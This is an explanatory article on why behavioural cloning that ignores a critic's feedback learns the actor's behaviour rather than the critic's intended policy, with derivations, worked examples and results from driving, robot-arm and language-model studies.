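# Behavioural cloning that ignores feedback, compared with imitation methods that use it

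## The actor, the critic and the learner

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by having it predict what somebody did. A person drives a car, plays a game or answers questions, and a log stores each situation with the action the person took. A model, now usually a neural network, learns to produce the logged action when given the logged situation. Cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that get behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. It does not require anyone to state what the behaviour is for, which is convenient when the person in the log was doing what everyone wanted. This becomes a problem when the model should follow the wishes of a second person, who has judged the logged actions, because the training leaves those judgments out.

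Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, set up such a case in a driving simulator. A driver recorded an hour of driving, keeping to the centre of the lane for twenty minutes and deliberately driving badly for the other forty. The bad driving consisted of weaving in a sine wave along one side of the road or the other, or moving to the edge, straightening out and coming back. A critic then watched the recording and marked errors with a steering wheel, turning it left where the car should have steered further left, and further for larger errors. A network had to learn lane-following from the recording and the critic's feedback.

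The weaving was meant to show the network how to get back from the edge of the road, since a network that has seen only good driving has no example of this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces this point to Pomerleau's 1988 work on self-driving. But somebody has to steer towards the edge first, and those steering movements are logged along with the good ones.

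The *actor* is whoever took the recorded actions, and the *actor's policy* is the probability of each action in each state of the data. The *critic* is whoever judges the actions and whose wishes count. The *intended policy* is what the critic wants done in each state. The *learner* is the model in training. *Human-Actor Human-Critic* (Beck, 2020) separated the actor from the critic and found, on synthetic data, that cloning without the feedback learns "a function unrelated to the intentions of the critic".

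### States, actions and values

A *state* is the information available for one decision. For the simulated car, it is a single camera image. An *action* is what the driver or the network does in response, here a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action in that state, written $\pi(a|s)$. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in one episode. Beck and colleagues sampled about two frames a second, so a ten-minute drive has roughly 1,200 decisions.

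The state in the log may differ from what the actor saw. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks round an obstacle that a robot's sensors miss. A robot that copies the motion will make the same detour even when nothing is in the way.

A *reward* is a number for how good a single step is. The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total reward one can expect from that state onward if the policy makes every decision. Fix the first action, let the policy take over afterwards, and the same sum is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The difference between them is the *advantage*,

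$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

Consider an example with one state, one decision and three possible actions: -1 (left), 0 (straight on) and +1 (right). The actor takes them with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic scores them -1, 0 and +1. If the scores serve as rewards, the value of the actor's policy is 0.5 × (-1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = -0.3. The advantages are then -0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. Driving straight on scores zero but has a positive advantage, because the actor's average score is lower.

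People who score a learner's actions may mean the scores as rewards or as advantages. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that the early TAMER system treated a trainer's scores as rewards to maximise, while MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017 modelled them as advantages, because trainers judge a learner that is improving differently from one whose performance is steady. A score of "good" can therefore mean that an action was right, or only that it was better than the learner's usual behaviour.

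### The data and the cloning objective

An ordinary imitation dataset contains pairs of state and action, $(s, a)$, and a critic adds feedback $f$ to make triples $(s, a, f)$. In Beck's formal version, the critic looks at the actor's action $a$, thinks of a better action $\tilde a$ close to the intended one, and gives the difference, $f = \tilde a - a$, so adding $f$ to $a$ recovers $\tilde a$. The critic can err, and Beck assumes that both the bias and the spread of the error grow in proportion to the distance between $a$ and the intended action.

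Cloning uses the first two entries. For $N$ recorded decisions it picks the model parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

$$L_{\log}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i).$$

Where actions are numbers and the model outputs a single one, $\pi_\theta(s)$, the usual form is the squared error:

$$L_{\mathrm{sq}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(a_i - \pi_\theta(s_i)\big)^2.$$

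The squared error is a special case of the log-likelihood. If each recorded action equals the model's output plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log-probability of one action is $(a_i - \pi_\theta(s_i))^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Neither the constant nor the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ affects which parameters minimise the loss, so maximising the log-likelihood gives the same parameters as minimising the squared error.

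The feedback $f_i$ appears in neither formula. The noise term, however, assumes that the actor's errors are random. The clone learns the intended policy only if each recorded action is the right action plus a random slip, and weaving for forty minutes doesn't fit that description.

A clone's performance also depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions the intended policy would produce. Full coverage is impossible in most large problems. Go has more than 10<sup>170</sup> board configurations, and Osa and colleagues report that AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from 30 million positions. Its network generalised to the rest well enough to play competitively. Data can also cover a state without including the right action for it. A weaving driver supplies plenty of images from the edge of the road, but if that driver always steers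 further out from there, the data lack the action the critic would rate highly.

An expert policy is *realisable* if the learner's model can represent it exactly. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. A network that can output only one angle per image cannot represent that policy. Even with more data, training it with squared error will produce the average angle, which points at the obstacle.

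Osa and colleagues list Widrow and Smith's linear regression (1964) and Chambers and Michie's look-up table (1969) as early examples of behavioural cloning. Pomerleau's ALVINN (1988) used a network with one small hidden layer to turn a 30-by-32 image into a steering command, and drove across North America. Learning from human judgments developed largely separately, in systems such as TAMER (2008), where a person scored the agent's own behaviour. Beck and colleagues knew of no earlier work on self-driving that combined scalar human feedback with recordings of another driver.

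Much of today's behavioural cloning happens in language models. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on written example answers, minimises the log-likelihood loss above. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and the horizon is the length of the answer.

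In their example of human judgment, a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, the other is to "just say you were busy", and a human labeller prefers the polite one. A model fine-tuned on both answers without the label learns to give either. In practice, developers fine-tune on answers they think are good and use the labelled pairs later.

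### Why ordinary imitation learning hides the problem

Textbook imitation learning involves one human, the expert. Osa and colleagues describe its goal as reproducing the behaviour of experts who demonstrate a desired task, and note that researchers often assume the demonstrations are optimal, or at least good. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the standard more exactly, as optimality under the demonstrator's own "internal" reward function. Whose reward function it is matters only if the critic is a different person who wants different things.

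If the actor drives as well as possible and then acts as critic of the recording, the wheel stays still and every $f$ is zero. Dropping that column from the dataset loses no information, so the standard formulation needs only states and actions, without a critic. The feedback column matters when the actor is deliberately exploring, is a beginner, or has a different goal. The states and actions alone don't distinguish such a dataset from a good one, and the cloning loss falls during training in either case.

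Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the same recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Its usual form also assumes that the actor was at least roughly optimal for that reward, so switching from cloning to IRL does not by itself mean that the learner uses the critic's feedback.

### What the critic can supply

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies their feedback along nine dimensions. For a learner with a fixed log of someone else's actions, the most important difference between kinds of feedback is how much a judgment narrows down the intended action.

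| Kind of feedback | In the driving case | What the learner can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (evaluative feedback) | -0.8 for this steering angle | How good the action was | What would have been better |
| Correction | Wheel turned some way to the left | Direction and approximate size of the change | The exact angle, if the critic misjudges |
| Ranking | The first of two clips is better | Which of the two the critic prefers | By how much, and whether either is any good |
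| Written critique | "You turned in too late" | A reason, sometimes a remedy | How to turn the words into an action |
| Expert's own action, on request | The angle the expert would choose here | The intended action in this state | What to do in states nobody asked about |

The difference between a score and a correction is easiest to see in Beck's data. A learner given only the size of $f$, without its sign, knows how far the action was from the intended one but not in which direction. For a single steering angle, that leaves two candidates for the intended action, while for several controls it leaves every action at that distance from the recorded one. In the three-action example, a learner that has seen only the action 0 with its score of 0 cannot tell whether to move up or down, and a correction of +1 would show that it should move up. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*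 (2024) gives a classroom example in which a pupil writes 18 + 17 = 25, and the teacher can mark it wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry.

Scores are easy to give, because a critic has to recognise good driving but need not be able to drive well. Asking the expert for the right action gives the learner the most information but is often impractical. Beck and colleagues first considered having the critic turn the wheel to the correct angle, but dropped the idea because that angle is very hard to estimate when the critic's steering has no effect on the car. DAgger, the best-known algorithm built on such queries, lets the learner act and has an expert label every state it reaches with the right action. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* notes that the expert was usually another program because, at least in robotics, the labelling would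 be too much work for a person.

Corrections fall between the two, and researchers can choose how precisely to read them. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats a relative correction as pointing to a set of acceptable actions and argues against converting it into one exact target. Beck and colleagues reduced the critic's wheel movements to scores between -1 and +1, while Beck's later paper kept them as corrections.

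*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that rankings leave strictly less doubt about the critic's reward than corrections or demonstrations do, even though each ranking only picks one of two behaviours. This is because a critic can rank any two behaviours, whereas a correction always compares a behaviour with an altered version that began in the same state. The theorem concerns comparisons across the entire space of behaviours, and a real critic will answer only a small fraction of those.

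Written critiques vary more than any other kind. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of language models, used critiques ranging from just "incorrect", to that verdict plus the right answer, to a step-by-step evaluation. A written critique may contain little useful information. In *Seq@K* (2026), language models read feedback on a failed attempt and try again. Critics who had not seen the grading rubric helped the models repair about as many faults as plain retries did, while critics who had seen it helped them repair many more.

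How much feedback helps also depends on the model receiving it. On coding tasks in the same study, a pass or fail result with no explanation helped Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which could work out why its code had failed, but made little difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash.

### Two words with a second meaning

In reinforcement learning, "critic" commonly means a piece of software. Actor–critic algorithms train an "actor", which is the learner's own policy, together with a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. Zeng and colleagues use the word this way when they describe PPO, a popular algorithm for fine-tuning language models, whose critic model estimates the advantage of each token. Such a critic predicts totals of a reward that comes from elsewhere, so *learned value function* is a clearer name for it. Beck's title plays on "actor–critic" by putting a human in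 both roles. "Critique" is ambiguous too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to any explicit judgment of a single behaviour, including a thumbs-down.

"Feedback" has an older meaning in control engineering, where it is the loop by which a system's actions change its later inputs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robotics around this loop. Osa and colleagues call a policy a feedback policy if it observes the state again before each action, and open-loop if it fixes its actions at the start. Cloning without feedback, in the sense of judgments, can still produce a feedback policy in the engineer's sense. The driving network is an example, because each steering angle it chooses moves the car and so changes the next image it receives. A small steering error can therefore lead to a stretch of road unlike any in the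 log.

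## What a clone learns when the judgments are left out

A longer recording would help with unfamiliar stretches of road, since they are partly a problem of too little data. Cloning without feedback has another problem that no amount of data fixes. Suppose the recording is endless and the model can represent any policy. Whatever the critic wants, training with the log-likelihood loss then reproduces the actor's action probabilities, and training with squared error reproduces the actor's average action.

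### What each loss converges to

Take a single state, and let the actor choose action $a$ there with probability $p(a)$ and the model with probability $q(a)$. Over an endless recording, the average of $-\log q(a)$ settles at the left-hand side of

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the actor's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Training can't change it, because $q$ does not appear in it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$. Since $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

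$$-\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \le \sum_a \big(q(a) - p(a)\big) \le 0.$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every action. The loss over a recording is the average of these single-state losses, weighted by how often each state occurs, and a flexible enough model can minimise all of them at once. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, with infinite data, maximum-likelihood cloning minimises the average KL divergence between the data's action distribution and the model's. A state that never occurs has zero weight, so the loss does not constrain what the clone does there.

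For the squared error, let $m$ be the actor's average action in the state and $c$ the single action the model outputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(a-m)^2\big] + (m-c)^2.$$

The cross term, $2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}[a-m]$, is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The remaining terms are the actor's variance, which the model cannot change, and $(m-c)^2$, which is smallest when $c = m$.

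In the three-action example, the actor chooses the actions that the critic scores -1, 0 and +1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-likelihood clone learns the same probabilities, so it also averages -0.3. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would average +0.6, but its log-likelihood loss is 1.71, against 1.03 for the clone, so training moves away from it. If a developer runs the clone by always taking its most probable action, it scores -1 every time, which is the lowest of the three scores and worse than the actor's average.

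The squared-error clone outputs 0.5 × (-1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = -0.3. This equals the average score only because the critic's scores in this example happen to equal the actions. Nobody took the action -0.3, and the critic never scored it. The clone's training loss is 0.61, while always outputting +1, the action the critic scores highest, would give 2.3.

An average action can be useless, like a steering angle that points at the obstacle between two good routes. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in several quite different positions. The average of those positions may not put the hand at the target. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of simulated driving, adds that a network trained with squared error may instead collapse onto one dominant choice.

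Researchers often deal with this by training a generative policy, such as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions and can represent several separate choices. It is less clear how much that helps. Datres and colleagues found few states with several distinct recorded actions in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and plain regression stayed competitive. A generative policy also doesn't make up for the missing judgments, because it reproduces the actor's choices more faithfully, including those the critic marked as errors.

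### Two critics and one recording

The general argument against cloning without feedback has four steps:

1. The cloning loss contains the recorded states and actions and leaves out the feedback.
2. Two critics with opposite wishes could judge the same recording.
3. Training on that recording therefore gives the same policy whichever of them judged it.
4. Where their wishes are opposite, no policy can serve both.

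So cloning fails at least one of the two critics, and the feedback has no part in determining which.

When behavioural cloning ignores feedback, its loss by definition doesn't include the critic's judgments, so changing those judgments doesn't change the policy it learns from the same demonstrations. Two training runs can still produce different policies, because neural networks start from random parameters and see the data in random order, but these differences have nothing to do with the critic. This argument doesn't apply to methods that put the judgments into the loss, such as *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026).

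Researchers commonly reuse one dataset for several purposes. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let software agents explore simulated robot bodies without any reward, and stored the states and actions. They labelled the same data with different reward functions and trained a separate policy for each function. For a two-legged walker, the rewards were for standing, walking and running. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward labels, nearly solved standing and walking from one such dataset and made real progress on running. The study also included behavioural cloning as a baseline. Cloning ignores the reward labels, so relabelling the data does not change what it learns, and the same clone has to be used for all three tasks.

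Suppose a second critic scores the actions in the three-action recording +1, 0 and -1. Any policy that averages $x$ from the original critic averages $-x$ from the new one, so no policy can average above zero with both. The clone averages -0.3 from the original critic and +0.3 from the new one. It scores higher with the new critic only because this actor happened to prefer going left.

This matters even when the critics aren't exact opposites. If one wants action $c_1$ in some state and the other wants $c_2$, then any single action differs from at least one of those two actions by at least half the distance between them.

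*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a broader theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a given reward function. If an agent picks a policy without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy and reward function. For a single decision scored between -1 and +1, the maximum is 2, so the policy's regret must be at least 1 under some reward function. The clone's regret is 0.7 under the opposed critic and 1.3 under the original critic, and the larger value is above this bound.

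### How far the objections reach

One can object that opposed critics are an artificial example. People usually record actors who are at least trying to do what the critic wants, and cloning them often works. Yarats and colleagues make a related point about the standard benchmarks for learning from fixed data. The data came from agents trained for the same task that researchers then used to test new policies, and plain cloning often scored very well.

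In many datasets, a clone can do well without feedback because the actor was well chosen. Somebody decided before training that this actor was worth copying, which is a single judgment about the entire recording. The critic's judgments of individual actions still have no effect on the clone. If the actor shares the critic's aims in four states out of five, the clone will copy the actor's actions in the fifth just as closely.

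The recording may also contain hints of what the critic wants, most simply as an explicit instruction in the state. For example, a prompt to a language model may ask for a short answer. A critic who wanted a long answer would have written a different prompt, so the two critics would no longer share a recording. But the clone learns how the actor responded to the instruction. If the actor ignored requests for brevity half the time, a clone that matches the actor's probabilities will also ignore them half the time.

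How people collect data can also hint at which behaviour is good. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed log with rewards and are pessimistic about anything the log doesn't cover. One example is a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The recorder stopped every attempt that touched the lava and let the others run on, so longer recordings tended to end nearer the key. The pessimistic learner treated short recordings as bad outcomes. It found the key even when the researchers negated the true rewards or replaced them with zeros or random numbers, while a clone trained on the same data failed.

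So the data did contain a clue to what the recorder wanted, enough to make up for a completely wrong reward. Li and colleagues saw similar effects across dozens of benchmark datasets, where policies trained on wrong rewards often beat both the clone and the actor. This weakens the claim that opposed critics could judge the same recording, since a critic who liked lava would have stopped different attempts. Cloning had the same data but did not exploit the clue. Taking only actions that appear in the log, one step at a time, can still lead into the lava when some of the recorded attempts did. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in a dataset may run against the user's intention, in which case even the right reward would not lead their algorithms to the right behaviour.

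A third reply is that the learner can start with some assumptions. In one version, perhaps it should assume the simplest wishes that could lie behind a recording. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails even when the actor and the critic are the same person. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's wishes, plus a planner, which turns those wishes into actions. Someone who wants $R$ and pursues it competently behaves exactly like someone who wants $-R$ and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it. Changing two signs turns a program that describes one of these people into a program that describes the other, so the two descriptions are about equally long. Some of the shortest descriptions are of a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

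Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of this result semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and that observation alone can't supply them. A separate critic makes the problem harder, because an observer who knew exactly what the actor wants still wouldn't know what the critic wants.

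The more promising version of the reply is that pretraining could start the model close to the intended policy. A language model's training data includes many human judgments of good and bad behaviour, and these may well resemble the critic's. But this information about the critic comes from outside the recording, and cloning afterwards pulls the model towards the actor's behaviour.

Suppose pretraining gives the model a preference for +1 in the three-action example, equivalent to 100 imaginary decisions that are all +1. After cloning 100 real decisions in the actor's usual proportions, the model averages (100 - 30) / 200 = +0.35 from the critic. After 10,000 decisions, it averages -0.29. More data makes this clone worse for the critic because it outweighs the pretrained preference, which was the only thing that favoured the critic's wishes. That preference persists most in states that the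 recording doesn't cover. An opposed critic who started from the same pretrained model would get the same clone, so pretraining changes which critic benefits without making the learner respond to either.

### The cosine case

A small experiment in Beck's 2020 thesis lets us calculate all of this exactly. The state is a number $s$, drawn uniformly from between -5 and 5, and the critic wants the action $\cos(s)$. The actor's recorded actions are drawn uniformly from between -1 and 1, regardless of the state.

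The actor's average action is 0 in every state. The best squared-error clone therefore outputs 0 everywhere, a flat line where the critic wants a wave. Its mean squared error against the critic's wishes is the average of $\cos^2(s)$ over the range,

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_{-5}^{5}\cos^2(s)\,ds = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin(10)}{20} \approx 0.473.$$

If the critic's target is $-\cos(s)$ instead, the recording and the clone stay the same, and the error is again 0.473. A log-likelihood clone has a larger error, about 0.806, because it reproduces the random actions, and their variance of 1/3 adds to the error.

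The flat line is the safest output for a learner that doesn't know which of the two critics it has. If a policy outputs $x$ in some state, its squared errors against $\cos(s)$ and $-\cos(s)$ average to $x^2 + \cos^2(s)$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. No learner that ignores the feedback can guarantee an error below 0.473 with both critics. But a learner with feedback from an error-free critic could add that feedback to each recorded action and recover $\cos(s)$ exactly at every recorded point.

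Beck trained small networks on 50, 100 and 150 such points. With so few points, a clone won't be perfectly flat because it will follow chance runs of high or low actions. Positive and negative actions are equally likely, so these runs bend it towards $-\cos(s)$ as often as towards $\cos(s)$. Beck also varied the quality of the critic, making the feedback error-free, noisy or biased. A clone that ignores the feedback faces the same problem in all three settings, and in this sense Beck called its function "unrelated" to what the critic intends. Losses that used the feedback did better on the same data.

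### Diluted, unrelated and opposed

"Unrelated" describes this dataset well, but not every actor. The comparison below keeps the states and the critic the same and changes only the actor. One actor takes the intended action 80% of the time and otherwise acts at random, another always acts at random, and a third always does the opposite of what the critic wants. The errors are those of the best squared-error clone.

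| Actor's relation to a critic who wants cos(s) | Recorded actions | Clone's output | Error if the critic wants cos(s) | Error if the critic wants -cos(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted | cos(s) with probability 0.8, otherwise random | 0.8 cos(s) | 0.019 | 1.532 |
| Unrelated | Random | 0 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| Opposed | -cos(s) | -cos(s) | 1.891 | 0 |

The opposed actor produces the worst clone, but its recording is very informative. Anyone who knew that the actor was doing the opposite could flip every sign and get the intended policy, and a single judgment from the critic might be enough to reveal this. Flipping the signs in the random recording would not help, because its actions are unrelated to the intended policy. The states and actions alone do not reveal which kind of actor made them. As the last two columns show, the same recording can be diluted relative to one critic and nearly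 the exact opposite of what another critic wants.

Yarats and colleagues include two roughly opposed tasks. They collected data while training a simulated cheetah to run forwards, then used that data to train it to run backwards. Data gathered purely for one task supported strong performance only on that task. A clone of a forward runner will run forwards even when the goal is to run backwards, and it will do so faster if the runner it copies is better.

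Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse the diluted case. In their model the actor follows the intended policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ at each decision and a noise policy $\nu$ otherwise:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a|s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a|s) + \eta\,\nu(a|s).$$

A log-likelihood clone converges to this mixture, including its noise. With $\eta = 0.2$, that may be tolerable for a single decision. But if every slip is a real error, an actor this noisy completes 31 decisions without an error in only about one in a thousand attempts.

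Sriraman and colleagues tested dilution on language models. In one task, a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The expert was another model that had learned to do this almost perfectly. With clean data, cloning learned faster than the other methods they compared. They then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with probability 0.2, and once a token was wrong, they corrupted every token after it. The student learned nothing from cloning this expert, even after more than a million expert interactions.

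Their other task was GSM-8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a smaller Gemma. The researchers controlled the noise through the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random as it rises. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems, while at temperature 4 it solved none. Students that cloned the temperature-4 answers stayed at zero throughout training. The higher temperature had changed only the sampling, not the teacher's underlying ability, but the students copied the answers as written.

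Subtracting the noise from a recording can fail when nobody knows how noisy the actor is, as Sriraman and colleagues show with a one-state example. For illustration, suppose that in a long recording the actor takes action A 60% of the time and otherwise follows some noise policy. The intended policy may always choose A, with the actor departing from it 40% of the time. Or the intended policy may itself choose A with probability 0.75 and otherwise follow the noise policy, with the actor departing from it 20% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.75 is also 0.6. Both accounts fit the recording equally well, and recording the same actor for longer would not show which is right.

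A dataset can also be diluted in some states and opposed in others. The driver Beck and colleagues recorded weaved on purpose part of the time. Steering away from the middle of the lane went against the critic's wishes, but steering back may have been what the critic wanted. An average over the whole recording would hide this difference.

### What more data can and cannot fix

Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy can expect in one episode, using the critic's idea of reward. The clone's shortfall splits into two parts:

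$$J(\text{intended}) - J(\text{clone}) = \underbrace{J(\text{intended}) - J(\text{actor})}_{\text{actor's shortfall}} + \underbrace{J(\text{actor}) - J(\text{clone})}_{\text{copying error}}.$$

The equation only subtracts $J(\text{actor})$ and adds it back, so it is trivially true. It is useful because dataset size appears in only one part. The actor's shortfall depends on what the actor does and on the critic's criteria, and was fixed before anyone trained a model.

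In the three-action example, the intended policy always takes +1 and scores 1, so the actor's shortfall is 1 - (-0.3) = 1.3. A log-likelihood clone learns the proportions of the three actions in the recording. Its average score will typically be within about 0.08 of the actor's -0.3 with 100 recorded decisions, and within 0.008 with 10,000. The extra data makes the copy ten times more accurate but does not reduce the actor's shortfall of 1.3.

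*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a bound on the copying error in longer tasks that is at most of order $H^2 S \log T / T$, where $H$ is the horizon, $S$ the number of states and $T$ the number of recorded episodes. Increasing $T$ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces that expression by a factor of 60. The horizon appears partly because a cloned policy's mistakes can compound.

Sriraman and colleagues restate another bound, which Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. It assumes that the actor's policy is one of a finite set of candidates. The bound on the distance between the clone's and the actor's distributions over entire episodes is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the number of recorded episodes. If the two distributions are nearly the same, every critic will give the clone and the actor nearly the same average score, so the guarantee on the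 copying error holds for all critics at once. But it doesn't guarantee that the actor was worth copying by any critic's standard. As Li and colleagues point out, the theory of imitation from fixed data shows only that a learner can get about as good as the actor.

Squared error needs a slightly different split because the clone approaches the actor's average action rather than the actor's policy. This average can perform better than the actor. In the cosine case, the random actor has an error of 0.806 and the flat clone has an error of 0.473, because averaging removes the random spread. The average can also perform worse, as with the robot arm whose average joint position misses the target. More data brings the clone closer to the actor's average but doesn't change the distance from that average to the intended action.

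A longer recording can reduce the actor's shortfall as well, but only if the learner knows exactly how the actor errs, meaning both $\eta$ and $\nu$ in the noise model. The learner can then look for the clean policy whose noisy version best fits the recording. Sriraman and colleagues prove that this works but can take an extremely large amount of data. When the intended policy is deterministic, the data their guarantee requires grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. For 31 decisions and $\eta = 0.2$, this factor is about 1,600, and it doubles with roughly every three further decisions. They also prove that in the worst case no method that learns only from a fixed recording can avoid this exponential growth.

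## When copying works without any judgments

Despite these problems, cloning often works well. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) calls it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control. Cloning can succeed without a critic if the actor already does what the critic wants, the model can represent the actor's policy, the actor's mistakes are scattered rather than systematic, and the actor and the learner see the same things.

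### The actor already does what the critic wants

If the actor's policy is the intended policy, the actor's shortfall is zero, and more data reduces the remaining copying error. This condition depends on the critic's standard as well as the actor's skill, so a clone of an average driver is fine if average driving satisfies the critic.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured how differences in demonstrators' skill affect cloning. They used robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations in which people steer a simulated robot arm. The Square task is to place a square nut on a rod, and the Can task is to move a can from a large bin to a smaller one. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, and robomimic labels two of the operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Guo and colleagues trained clones on up to 100 demonstrations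 from the better pair, the worse pair or a mixture of both. They then calculated how many demonstrations from each kind of dataset a clone needs to reach the same success rate.

On Square, with robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds, about 62 demonstrations by the worse operators were as useful as 40 by the better ones, a ratio of 1.55 (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73). Most of the difference came from speed. The worse operators' demonstrations lasted nearly twice as long, and their clones were slow too. With 100 demonstrations, these clones succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while clones of the better operators only went from 55% to 57%. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11, so the two groups' demonstrations were almost equally useful. On Can, the longer limit only reduced the ratio from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explains much less of the difference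 there.

The mixed datasets generally did worse than they would have if each demonstration were worth as much as it is in a dataset from its own group. The table shows Square at 25 seconds, using a second evaluation that pooled the last five saved versions of each policy. In that evaluation, the ratio for the worse operators was 1.60.

| Share of demonstrations from the worse operators | Number needed to match 40 from the better operators | Number expected if values simply added up |
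|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47 | 44 |
| 50% | 56 | 49 |
| 75% | 63 | 56 |
| 100% | 64 | 64 |

The gap in the 25% row is within the margin of error, but the other two mixtures clearly needed more data than expected. In the main evaluation, the half-and-half dataset needed 13–14% more than expected at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, its clones succeeded less often than clones of the worse operators alone (47% against 52%).

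The worse operators' demonstrations were longer, so they supplied 66% of the training examples in the half-and-half dataset. Guo and colleagues then gave every demonstration equal weight, but the extra cost was still 14%, so this imbalance wasn't the reason for it. Their results are consistent with another explanation: people who work at different speeds take different actions in the same situation, and these conflicting examples make training harder.

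Adding 40 demonstrations from the worse operators to 40 from the better ones still helped, about as much as adding 18 more good ones. But Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, got better policies on the same two tasks by discarding the least smooth demonstrations. Dataset size may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues added to sets of 12 to 40 demonstrations, where almost any extra coverage helps, while Sojib and colleagues started with 270. The exact ratios probably won't carry over to other settings, because they come from two simulated tasks and four operators.

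### The model can represent the actor

Researchers long believed that cloning was bound to do badly on long tasks because its errors compound. If a clone gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions wrong, its first mistake can come at any of the episode's $H$ steps and ruin the rest. The expected loss can be as large as about $\varepsilon H R$, where $R$ is the most reward an episode can earn. When every decision can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $H$, so the loss can grow with the square of $H$.

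Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee with no explicit dependence on the horizon. Let $n$ be the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model can represent, which they take to be finite. If the expert is deterministic and realisable, meaning that it is one of those policies, then cloning with the log-likelihood loss gives

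$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\delta = 0.05$. With 1,400 recorded episodes, the clone's success rate will be within about 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether an episode takes ten decisions or ten thousand.

The proof treats an entire episode as a single data point. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of an episode is

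$$P_\pi = P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h|s_h)\,P(s_{h+1}|s_h,a_h).$$

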